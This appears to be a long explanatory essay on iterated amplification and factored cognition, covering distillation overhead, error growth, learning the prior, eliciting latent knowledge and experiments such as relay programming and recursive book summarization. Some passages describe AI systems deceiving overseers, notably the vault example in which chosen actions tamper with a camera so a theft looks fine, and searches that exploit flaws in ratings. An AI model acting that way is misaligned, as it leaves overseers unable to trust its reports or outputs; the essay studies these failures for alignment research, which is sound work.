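An end-to-end network of the same size has the same limit, so it is the fair comparison. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) described his goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. He was working on counterparts to reinforcement learning. In forum discussions that year, he said he didn't mind if amplification failed at a task that a reinforcement learning agent couldn't solve either, but he thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method.

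Two trained networks of the same size take the same amount of computation to run, so any overhead must come from training. Producing the answers is only part of that overhead, because X also has to learn to answer the subquestions. An end-to-end network that compares transit designs can devote all its capacity to that comparison, whereas X must also be able to answer whatever H might ask about soil conditions, interest rates or waiting times. In wildcard search this adds little overhead, because the subquestions are just easier versions of the question. For transit systems the overhead could be far larger than the doubling in the experiment, although some of the knowledge needed for the subquestions would also be useful to the end-to-end network.

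Iterated amplification can compete with end-to-end training if learning the task together with all its subquestions isn't much harder than learning the task alone. This is a better test of competitiveness than the size of the tree. When a critic objected that an exhaustive search through a tree would be hopelessly slow, Christiano replied that the hypothetical tree was never supposed to be competitive, and that its inefficiency mainly affects how many rounds of training are necessary.

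A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested a tougher competitor than reinforcement learning. Some versions of amplification split tasks into very small pieces for safety, so that no overseer sees enough to be manipulated. A rival could use the same scheme with larger pieces. The commenter thought a safe method should be able to compete with such a minor variation on itself. Christiano's goal doesn't guarantee this, because he deliberately limited the comparison to certain kinds of reinforcement learning. But a company choosing a method would have no reason to limit the comparison in the same way.

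### How errors build up

Distillation always leaves X a little less accurate than H with X's help, because X only imitates the answers they produce together. In the next round, H uses X's imperfect answers as subanswers.

Let *e* be X's error rate after some round. Suppose that a single wrong subanswer is enough to spoil the final answer, and that each round of distillation adds an error of its own, ε. With *q* subquestions, the error rate after the next round is at most

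*qe* + ε.

For *q* = 5 and ε = 0.1%, the errors grow as follows. The last column assumes the errors are independent.

| Further rounds | Upper bound on errors | If errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 54.2% |

The upper bounds are 0.1% multiplied by 1, 6, 31, 156 and 781, which are the numbers of questions in trees of width 5 with zero to four levels below the root. X no longer has to make all those calls, but under these assumptions it still inherits an error from each of them. To keep the bound below 10% for a tree of depth 20, each round could add an error of at most about 8 × 10^−16, which no amount of ordinary training is likely to achieve.

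The assumptions are harsher than the conditions in most real tasks. If somebody slightly misjudges the cost of maintaining a tram line, the tram may still be the better choice. An overseer can also catch some mistakes. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for the first point on the way and checks whether it is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark instead of a wrong distance. When choosing a first step, H compares X's suggestion with an alternative and keeps whichever is closer to the goal. X also keeps practising easy questions while it learns harder ones, so the errors at the bottom of the tree can keep shrinking.

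In permutation powering, errors grew much more slowly than the bound allows. X's accuracy on squares and cubes, which H could answer without help, quickly approached 100%. At each greater depth, the accuracy of H′ with X's help was only slightly lower than X's accuracy one level down. However, the task has just five levels, with the last covering 32 to 63 applications, and each answer depends on only two subanswers from X. The results are encouraging for trees of about this size, but they provide little evidence about a tree with twenty levels and five branches at each junction.

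Real errors may also be harder to remove than these. All the copies of X are the same network, so if X is wrong about how passengers choose between buses and trams, every copy will be wrong about it. Taking a vote among several copies corrects only the mistakes they don't share.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go and chess, learns in a very similar way but is better protected against errors in what its network learns. It uses the network to search through possible moves, trains the network to predict the results of the search, and then searches again with the improved network. If the network learns to misjudge Go positions, AlphaZero will start losing games, and the rules determine who has lost. Iterated amplification was designed for tasks without such rules. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines answers, so a mistake that H cannot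 recognise will pass into the next round as a correct answer.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His list of possible fatal flaws included errors that amplification makes worse and nobody can easily control. A commenter proposed an experiment that could measure this danger. AlphaZero is trained on outcomes that the rules of the game determine from the whole board, without error. Researchers could instead use a judge that depends on the network's own advice, as H depends on X, and see whether learning becomes unstable.

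### How can a network learn shortcuts that nobody shows it?

Another objection concerns creative insight. People sometimes think about a problem for months before a solution suddenly occurs to them. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suspected that the brain is searching, guided by rules of thumb that we cannot observe. People can't break down rules they don't know into subquestions, but a model trained on results could still learn something equivalent because it works. To match that model, X would need shortcuts that never appear in the explicit tree it is supposed to imitate.

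Christiano answered that the tree may contain a search, however slow. If a reinforcement learning agent can find a creative solution by trying things out, H can ask copies of X to propose solutions and judge them. The critic objected that an exhaustive search would make amplification exponentially slow. Christiano replied that AlphaZero faces the same problem. AlphaZero explores a small part of the game tree, trains a network to imitate the search quickly though imperfectly, and uses that network to explore further.

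Suppose the solution to a puzzle is a string of twenty zeros and ones, so there are 1,048,576 possibilities. X first trains on much shorter puzzles and learns to recognise beginnings that cannot lead to a solution. If it can then rule out enough of them to leave an average of 1.2 options at each digit, only 1.2^20, or about 38, possibilities remain. X would then have learned a shortcut that nobody demonstrated, as it might have done in wildcard search.

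The critic gave a good counterexample. Suppose X has learned that the first digit of a solution nearly always depends on whether some number in the puzzle is odd or even. H gives it a puzzle one digit longer, fixes the first digit as 0, and asks one copy of X to find the rest. H then asks a second copy to do the same with 1. Neither copy has to choose a first digit, so H never uses what X has learned about first digits, and the search takes as long as before.

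Another participant suggested that H first ask X how likely a string beginning with 0 is to lead to a solution. X could estimate this from what it has learned, and H would search the more promising half first. This works in the example, but only because H thought of the right question. If X had instead learned some unusual procedure for generating good guesses, H would have no reason to ask about it. The participant conceded that this approach would lose some shortcuts, but hoped that enough would remain for the search to get deeper with each round.

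The reply therefore works for problems in which experience with small cases helps with large ones and the overseer can ask questions that draw on that experience. Many search problems meet both conditions. Guessing a password from its encrypted form doesn't, but an end-to-end network would fail at that too. Amplification is at a disadvantage on problems where a network trained on results can learn a shortcut that the overseer's questions cannot draw on.

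Even a successful search may bring back the danger that decomposition was meant to avoid. Christiano said that the hard part was to search "without introducing malign optimization". If H tries a million transit designs and keeps the one that X rates highest, that design may be excellent, or it may exploit a flaw in X's ratings. End-to-end training on reported satisfaction has the same weakness. The more amplification relies on search to keep up with reinforcement learning, the more it needs ratings that can't be exploited.

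A related objection is that distillation looks circular. Researchers decompose questions because they don't want to train a model on final answers alone, without any control over how it reaches them. Yet the fourth process trains X on only questions and final answers. A forum participant asked why anyone would bother with the small steps if training discards them. A few experts talking normally could produce the same kind of data with much less effort.

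Decomposition is probably a waste of experts' time on questions they can answer themselves. It is useful when no group of experts could answer or judge the whole question, because the amplified system can then supply answers that developers couldn't get any other way. These answers also differ from those that end-to-end training would reward, because they come from steps an overseer chose rather than from a measure such as reported satisfaction.

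But X doesn't have to follow those steps. Somebody who approved every junction of the tree would have approved the training data, not the reasoning of the finished network. Christiano planned to add methods for examining what a network is doing and for preventing disastrous behaviour in unusual situations. He listed the possible failure of each among the flaws that could make his approach unworkable. The computation these methods require would add to the overhead, and the doubling measured in 2018 doesn't include it.

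### Distillation with language models

Language models have since made the distillation step much easier to try on ordinary questions. A group of models, or one model that reasons at length, replaces the overseer and its helpers, and a system that uses less compute learns from the output.

Aluru, Malik and Patankar (2025), in *SMAGDi*, trained a small system on debates among five agents built on Meta's Llama language models. The agents debated questions from StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer requires several unstated steps, and from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The five agents had 40 billion parameters in total, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network behaves. The smaller system had 6 billion and kept 88% of the group's accuracy.

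Aluru and colleagues trained the student on graphs of the debates, which recorded the individual steps, whether they were correct, and how the agents influenced one another. This worked substantially better than standard distillation. *AgentArk* (2026), which trained single agents on the reasoning of several, reports a similar result. Its most effective methods used a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step. Preserving some of the steps partly answers the complaint that distillation discards them, although a student that writes down convincing steps hasn't necessarily used them to reach its answer.

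The student in *SMAGDi* still splits questions at inference, where one part decomposes the question and another solves the subquestions. Unlike X, it therefore doesn't replace the tree with a single call. It saves compute by using a smaller system and avoiding repeated debates.

Distillation can work without changing the network. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a language model reason before it acts improves results on tasks with many steps, but takes three to six times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). The model uses much of this extra output to work out the same procedures again for every task. The researchers had a coding agent read a small collection of earlier attempts and write a short guide to the procedures. They then added the guide to the instructions of GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning switched off.

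They tested it on simulated household chores, customer service for a telecoms company and for a shop, and spreadsheet editing. On new tasks, the guide recovered between 55% and more than 100% of the improvement that reasoning would have brought, exceeding 100% on two of the four benchmarks. The model used 2.7 to 6 times fewer output tokens than with reasoning. It has to read the guide each time, but the guide only has to be written once, like the notebook in the cell example.

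Unlike the 2018 experiment, these results show useful savings on realistic tasks, but the savings are much smaller than iterated amplification would need. The teachers use a few times as much compute as the students, whereas a tree of width 5 and depth 20 uses trillions of times as much as one call. The benchmarks also have known answers, so the researchers could see what the students had lost. None of these results shows a student helping to produce its successor's training answers over repeated rounds, which is when the errors in the table above would start to multiply.

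Another result from Singh and colleagues casts doubt on how much the compute-intensive teacher contributed. When the coding agent wrote its guide using only attempts made without reasoning, the guide was still competitive, though whether attempts with or without reasoning worked better depended on the task. Much of the benefit apparently came from comparing many attempts at similar tasks, and attempts without reasoning were often good enough for that.

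## Predicting a molecule's properties: skills learned from data

An overseer can split a question only if the parts make sense on their own, and some skills can't be divided into such parts. A bilingual speaker translates a sentence without knowing which rules she followed. A neural network's skill may come from millions of numbers that training adjusted to fit a large dataset, and nobody may have a short argument for why its answers are right.

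The computer engineer Wei Dai pressed this point in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a spring 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, he and Christiano argued at length about whether iterated amplification could match such a network.

### From translation to molecules

They began with translation, which a machine can learn from pairs of sentences without any theory of language. Wei Dai couldn't see how an overseer who works on small pieces could match such a machine, except by carrying out the network's arithmetic by hand as a "human transistor". Christiano suggested splitting the task into finding a sentence's meaning and expressing it in the other language. Copies of the model would list what each phrase might mean, check whether it was an idiom, and judge which combination of meanings was most plausible.

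Wei Dai objected that this route requires linguistics. Networks could learn to translate, but as far as he knew they couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate that way. Amplification might therefore depend on an intermediate skill that is harder to learn than the final one. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on his method. Language models have since become good at both skills, so translation is no longer a very troubling example.

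Wei Dai gave an example of a task whose subtasks are much harder to learn than the task itself, which would make amplification uncompetitive. He asked Christiano to imagine a network that learns from data to predict some property of a molecule. If the overseer knows quantum mechanics, one subtask will be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn than predicting the property. If not, one subtask will be to discover quantum mechanics, which seems harder still.

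Today's models can state the theory, but applying it still takes a lot of computation. An exact description of *n* interacting particles with two states each takes 2^*n* numbers, or about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty particles. Chemists use approximations that need far fewer numbers, but these don't always work. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* describes many problems in quantum chemistry as out of reach of the best classical algorithms and supercomputers. One concerns FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use.

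Christiano replied that amplification only has to find whatever structure lets the end-to-end network make the prediction, which doesn't require doing quantum mechanics. He thought an exponentially large tree would solve the problem easily, but that once distillation was involved, many branches would get stuck because the model couldn't learn to handle them. Sometimes the structure would be an opaque rule that predicts well for no visible reason, and developers would need a separate argument that it was safe to use. Elsewhere in the thread he compared this to a black box containing twenty logic gates wired at random. Someone who can see only the box's inputs and outputs will at some point have to guess and check, whatever the approach to alignment.

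Wei Dai then asked why anyone should look for opaque rules inside the tree, since developers would have to worry about their safety both there and during distillation, and suggested that the overseer could instead train an ordinary network on measurements of molecules, inspect it with whatever tools were available, and use it as a helper in the next round. Christiano agreed that this could happen, although he saw more natural ways to combine the two. He added that amplification would probably have to replicate or verify most of the work the network does implicitly, because otherwise the overseer couldn't judge it.

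Christiano's reply keeps the method competitive but gives up part of its appeal. If trial and error produces the rule, no person has approved the steps behind it, and the overseer has the same kind of evidence as a developer who trains end to end. Christiano called searching for trees that do well empirically "scary business" because it brings back all the normal problems of machine learning.

### What it costs to consult the data

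The overseer could also give the tree access to the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains a million molecules with their measured boiling points. A separate copy of the model looks at each molecule and reports what can be inferred from it about the new one, and other copies combine the reports two at a time. With a million leaves and 999,999 junctions, a single prediction takes about two million steps.

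A network that trains on the same data for a hundred passes processes 100 million examples, after which each prediction takes one call. The tree takes as many steps to make fifty predictions as the network takes to train, and it has to go through the whole dataset again for each new prediction. Distillation would not make the tree competitive, because using the tree to produce a million training answers would take two trillion steps, 20,000 times as many as training the network directly.

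The tree's predictions would probably also be worse, because a regularity that only shows up across thousands of molecules is easy to miss when each copy sees one or two. Christiano later said that a decomposition with access to the data still has to decide what to do with them, and that its method has to be at least as useful as machine learning.

Decomposition compares better with end-to-end training when data are scarce, because that is when an overseer's knowledge of physics helps most. According to the trade publication PharmTech (2026), descriptions of molecules based on quantum mechanics improve predictions in some cases, particularly with small datasets. With millions of measurements, much of the advantage of knowing the physics may disappear.

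### Learning the prior

A sensible chemist would study a million measurements once and write down what she learned, rather than go back to them for every question. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a way to do this when there is too much data for anyone to study.

Let *D* be the dataset of pairs (*x*, *y*), here a molecule and its boiling point, and let *D*\* be the new molecules, which may be of a different kind. Developers would normally fit a network to *D* and apply it to *D*\*. What it predicts for unfamiliar molecules then depends on technical details of the training, which may have little to do with what a chemist would find plausible. Christiano would instead look for a set of background claims, *z*, and ask people two kinds of questions. How plausible is *z*? And if *z* is true, how likely is *y* for this particular *x*? The best claims are

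*z*\* = argmax over *z* of [ log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) ],

where the sum covers every pair in *D*. The first term favours claims that people find plausible before they see the data. The second favours claims that would have led people to predict the measurements correctly. Since people can't make these judgements for a million molecules and every candidate *z*, a network learns to imitate them. Once the search has found *z*\*, people use it to make predictions for a sample of the new molecules, and a network trained on those predictions deals with the rest.

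Suppose people give one set of claims a prior probability of 1% and a much stranger set one in a million. They judge that each measured result had a probability of 0.8 under the plausible claims and 0.9 under the strange ones. The strange claims start out 10,000 times less probable, but each measurement raises their probability relative to the plausible claims by a factor of 1.125, so they become the more probable set after 79 measurements. If both sets had predicted the measurements equally well, the plausible claims would have remained more probable with any amount of data.

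Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gives an example of such a tie in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). In a set of dog photographs, every husky stands on snow, so "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit them equally well. A network might learn either description. If it learned the second, which people would reject immediately, it would misidentify huskies on grass.

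The savings depend on how long it takes to find *z*\*. The table is based on a search that tries 1,000 candidates and checks each against the whole dataset. It counts every step as the same amount of computation, which wouldn't be true in practice, and leaves out the final round of training on people's predictions.

| Method | Steps before the first prediction | Steps including 10,000 predictions |
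|---|---|---|
| Tree that consults the dataset each time | 0 | 20 billion |
| End-to-end network, 100 passes through the data | 100 million | about 100 million |
| Learning the prior, 1,000 candidates | 1 billion | about 1 billion |

On these assumptions, learning the prior takes ten times as many steps as end-to-end training but only a twentieth as many as the tree. Barnes also expects it to save a lot of compute. She thinks debate without *z* could answer the same questions only if its tree had branches the size of the whole training dataset at arbitrary points, which would take what she considers a ridiculous amount of compute.

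A thousand candidates may be far too few, however, because there is no method for choosing which word of a long text to change that compares to using calculus to adjust a network's numbers during training. With a million candidates, the search would take a trillion steps, fifty times as many as the tree needs for all 10,000 predictions. Christiano suggested having people propose changes to *z* and training a network to imitate their proposals, but he listed the difficulty of the search among the main threats to competitiveness.

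### How large the background claims must be

Christiano also worried about the quality of the predictions. People who have read a few pages of *z* won't predict as well as someone who spent years practising on *D*, let alone a network that trained on all of it. His answer was to let *z* grow into something like a library. People would consult it through amplification or debate, in which models cite the few passages that matter for a question. He thought the text might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that makes the predictions. Since nobody could write it all down, another network would produce any part of it on request.

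A commenter, jon_crescent, asked whether this could work without a small core of insights that explains the data, the way the laws of physics explain the movements of the planets. Christiano replied that the weights of a trained network are already a compressed version of *D*, and that *z* only has to compete with those weights, so he expected *z* to be about as large as the network. He had imagined something much bigger when he wrote the post, but had "generally moved away from that kind of perspective", partly because an argument can have a flaw that nobody can locate. He now thought that *z* would have to reflect the structure of the end-to-end network.

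This makes *z* smaller but not readable. At one number per second, a person would need about 32 years to read a network with a billion numbers, and would probably understand very little of it. Christiano called the task really hard and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem". He planned to start by assuming that a person has plenty of time to study *z*, and to address limited time later.

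A short *z* isn't enough in the molecule example. The basic equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page, and any chemist would find them plausible. But to predict a boiling point from them, the reader has to simulate a great many molecules, which was Wei Dai's difficulty. A longer *z* could contain shortcuts, such as how much each kind of side chain tends to raise the boiling point. The network has presumably learned a huge collection of these, so it can make predictions with little computation, but its weights are hard to read.

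Barnes considers making *z* a network with written notes on what each part does. People could then leave some of the work to the network. A blind person could classify dogs by running the parts labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat", without calculating anything from pixels. But the notes may be wrong. If somebody labels the snow detector "husky", the network still classifies every training photograph correctly, so to catch the mistake, people have to notice that this "husky detector" doesn't depend on ears or a tail. People can feasibly do this for dogs because they are good at vision. Barnes finds it much less clear how to help anyone understand instructions about how proteins fold.

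Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could supply a useful prior at all. He argued that people are bad at judging the probability of even fairly simple statements, and that *z* would contain many claims that interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that nobody has a better prior than the best judgement of people with AI assistance, and that these people could always adopt the network's own prior if they thought it was better. That is true, but if they did so for molecules, they would again be trusting a network they couldn't explain.

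### Keeping the network and adding a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes keeping the end-to-end network and extracting the information it uses. It adds a second output to the network, called a reporter, which answers people's questions using the network's internal computation. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The gap between those two models is much the same one that makes *z* hard to write.

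If a reporter worked, it would help competitiveness a lot, because developers could use the same predictor as their rivals instead of rebuilding the network's skill from subquestions. The overhead would be training the reporter and running it when somebody had a question.

The report's main example is a vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system picks a series whose result looks good to people. The chosen actions could let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the network must in some way represent that someone will tamper with the camera. Something similar could happen with molecules. A network could correctly predict that a poisonous compound will pass a toxicity test, when the compound passes only because it destroys the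 dye that reveals dead cells.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the network represents into human terms gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, so training can't distinguish between them. Their answers differ only in cases where people are fooled, which are the cases for which developers want a reporter. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the second reporter scores better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

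Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of remedies and argued that none was sufficient. They were still optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers a much smaller version of this problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across it. The scientists in the example see only the readings of two sensors. They notice a surprisingly frequent pattern and suppose that an object, which they name a glider, causes it. They then train a network that reproduces the readings, including the frequency of the pattern, so they expect something inside it to correspond to gliders. But they don't know what a glider consists of, so they don't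 know what to look for. An overseer who had never heard of quantum mechanics would have the same problem with a network that predicts boiling points.

### Checking predictions by experiment

Decomposition may be able to use the network's skill without reproducing or explaining it. An overseer comparing two drugs could treat the network as a laboratory instrument and use its prediction of each drug's solubility as one leaf of the tree. The overseer would then only need evidence that the predictions are accurate.

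Gathering this evidence can take few measurements. Suppose chemists pick 300 of the network's predictions at random, measure the molecules, and find no errors. If the network were wrong about 1% of such molecules, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or its dataset, or on whether anyone understands how the network works.

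Testing also helps when the overseer uses the network to search. Suppose that 100 out of a million molecules have a useful property, and that the network selects all of them but also one in a thousand of the others. About 1,000 of its 1,100 selections will be wrong. Chemists who test all 1,100 will find the 100 good ones with about a thousandth of the work of testing all million molecules.

In 2018, Christiano's condition was that amplification should replicate *or* verify the network's work, so experiments could partly meet it. He also pointed out in the thread that a well-meaning human assistant who had noticed a correlation, but couldn't learn anything about its cause, would have to rely on the correlation too. He didn't think any clever idea about AI could avoid the resulting mistakes without making the system less competitive.

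However, random tests are poor at finding rare failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Learning the prior*, imagined a model that trains on *N* answers and then has to give 10*N* more. If each answer has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method limits only the average error, and that developers need something else for failures too rare to appear in training.

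Some experiment must also be able to prove the prediction wrong, as Quantum Frontiers notes about scientific predictions in general. Boiling points are easy to measure, but no developer can wait twenty years to find out whether a drug causes cancer before starting the next round of training. Barnes accepts experiments as a source of training answers, but thinks they are unlikely to cover everything a model might have learned. And if a compound destroys the dye in a toxicity test, repeating the test will give the same wrong result every time.

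## Relay programming and book summaries: decomposition tried on real work

The amplification experiment of 2018 couldn't show whether people can decompose realistic tasks, because a short program did all the decomposing. The research group Ought tested this with people. It used the term "factored cognition" for many workers solving a hard problem while each sees only a small, self-contained part of it.

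### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, suggested a game of relay programming. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers played it with puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started a program. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of this took over the notes and code, and so on until a player found the correct answer.

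The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 288 turns, about seven per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or between 13 and 60 hours for all 40. The relay's total time falls within that range, but it solved only a tenth of the problems. The comparison is rough, because Ought didn't measure how long people took alone, and many chains ended early, with only 25 of the 40 problems getting more than five players.

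Players spent much of their time catching up on earlier work. One remembered ten-page documents that took the entire turn to read, and found it easiest to contribute when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For a problem about primes, that step was to write a fast primality test, which a player could do without knowing the rest of the problem.

If a turn lasts *t* minutes and catching up takes *c* of them, the overhead is *t* / (*t* − *c*).

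| Minutes to catch up | Overhead with 10-minute turns | Overhead with 30-minute turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.36 |
| 10 | No progress | 1.5 |

The notes also get longer. Suppose each player adds notes that take a minute to read. The first player then works for ten minutes, the second for nine, and the tenth for one. Together they do 55 minutes of work, and the eleventh player spends the whole turn reading. After that, adding people doesn't help unless somebody shortens the notes. Some players did spend their turns tidying up, and others began to cross out or label entries so that later players would know what to skip.

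Mistakes were hard to find under these conditions. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on one problem for almost seven hours. One line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. To find a bug like this, a player usually has to understand both the problem and the code, which is difficult in ten minutes.

### Wentworth's objection

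The alignment researcher John Wentworth had expected the relay to fail. In August 2022, he published what he called an uncharitable rant about problem factorisation and said his considered views were kinder. A relay participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

Wentworth saw this as a small instance of what happens in companies. Firms have a strong financial incentive to divide intellectual work well, but in his experience they are bad at it even when employees want to help. In one of his examples, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two together. A tree of models that imitate people would have the same trouble. Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive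 markets divide some problems very well. But he thought a safety method based on decomposition needs nearly every subproblem to divide well, since one that doesn't can ruin the result.

The relay by itself is weak evidence for such a general claim. Ought reported that progress was sometimes cumulative, and that the players on one puzzle quickly built on each other's work and solved it. Results on a problem that someone can solve alone in ten minutes are also weak evidence about problems too big for any one person.

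The players were also beginners. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work, and thought practice might improve their strategies. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plans, thought the players would have done much better if they had agreed on a procedure beforehand. He added that this preparation would take less work for AI, since developers can work out a procedure once and every copy of a model can use it, whereas a company has to train each employee.

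Shah also thought the turns were too short. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with harder problems. The table above supports this view. If catching up takes eight minutes, the longer turns reduce the overhead from 5 to 1.36. But each turn then takes three times as much of a person's time, which matters if developers want to use the turns as training examples.

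Wentworth accepted the argument about reusing a procedure but wanted somebody to test it on people. He was less impressed by another of Shah's points, that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would imitate an organisation of 2^100 workers, because organisations seem to get worse as they grow. Wei Dai replied that economists explain most such inefficiency by conflicts of interest, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth had worked in startups where about twenty people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

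One commenter described a problem that longer turns and better notes would not solve. Ten engineers designing a product together constantly explain things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. No one can tell in advance which facts the person working on the laser will need. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would never learn enough about each other's work to notice such solutions. This seems to me the more serious objection to decomposition, and the relay hardly tested it.

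### Judging an argument from fragments

The relay was a chain, whereas amplification uses trees whose branches people can work on separately. Ought built software for such trees and tried it in 2019. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran the group, said its early experiments were small and relied on volunteers who knew the research. He planned longer ones with paid contractors.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a task in which people checked an answer instead of finding one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step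 and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole argument failed.

The experiment compared judges who saw only the claim (depth 0), judges who saw the claim with quotations (depth 1), and groups who judged a tree with subclaims in between (depth 2).

| Depth | Judgements collected | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
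| 0 | 826 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 344 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 1,552 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The extra level took four and a half times as many judgements as depth 1 and raised accuracy by four percentage points, too little to show that it helped. Even these figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the settings for the table after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely, so the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55% at depth 2, and calling every claim false would have given 51%.

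Reading the whole review, which was about 5,000 characters long, would have taken perhaps four minutes. Checking a claim at depth 2 took about 32 judgements, so even at 30 seconds each, the judges would have needed 16 minutes, on top of the experts' work on the tree. The method makes little sense for a single film review, but Ought eventually wanted to check claims about whole collections of books, which no judge could read.

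Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college, but no short quotation did. For eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under one setting, the judges had overlooked that some key evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted.

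Ought later worked on Elicit, a research assistant that divides work on scientific papers among language models. By August 2022, about 10,000 people used it each month. Withholding context from a model can also make its stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what actually determined its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found this when language models answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, because they had less opportunity to use hints from it without mentioning them.

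### Summarising a book from its summaries

Wentworth complained that two papers had got decent results only by choosing tasks that are easy to decompose and fixing the decomposition in advance. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI summarised novels, fits that description. They chose books because judging a summary of one takes people so long. Their labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

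A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or 450 words. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarised them again. The process repeated with up to eight summaries at a time until one was left, usually at the fourth level. Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten.

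Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they mostly compared pairs of summaries. Their comparisons were used to train a second model to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as rewards for reinforcement learning. A labeller judging a summary of summaries read only the summaries it was based on, not the book.

Decomposition saved a great deal of human time, because each small task took about a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. The project's largest models used around 100,000 summaries and comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate that the same number of hours would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. At 13 hours per book, that is about 26,000 hours. They did not train a model on whole-book summaries for comparison. They thought this would probably have been infeasible, because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens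 at once.

To test the system, labellers read the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries scored significantly higher on average.

Models trained with feedback on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on all levels of the summary tree. More training on the full tree made the largest model worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

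### How the number of calls grows

A book of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, and therefore 223 passages. If the program joins eleven summaries at the next level and eight at every level above, the model needs

223 + 21 + 3 + 1 = 248 calls.

| Words in the book | Passages | Summaries of summaries | Total calls | Calls per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 112 | 14 | 126 | 2.5 |
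| 100,000 | 223 | 25 | 248 | 2.5 |
| 200,000 | 445 | 48 | 493 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,223 | 234 | 2,457 | 2.5 |

The computation grows linearly with the book's length, as it did for adding up a list by halves, and a book eight times as long needs only about one more level of summaries. Wu and colleagues point out that distillation would save little computation here, because most of it goes into reading the passages, which a single model would also have to read.

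Book summarization has a milder form of the handover problem in relay programming. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without the beginning, so the model also received as many earlier summaries as would fit. With 600 tokens for the passage and 128 for the new summary, there was room for 1,320 tokens of earlier summaries, more than twice the length of the passage. Over 223 passages, these summaries add at most about 294,000 tokens of input.

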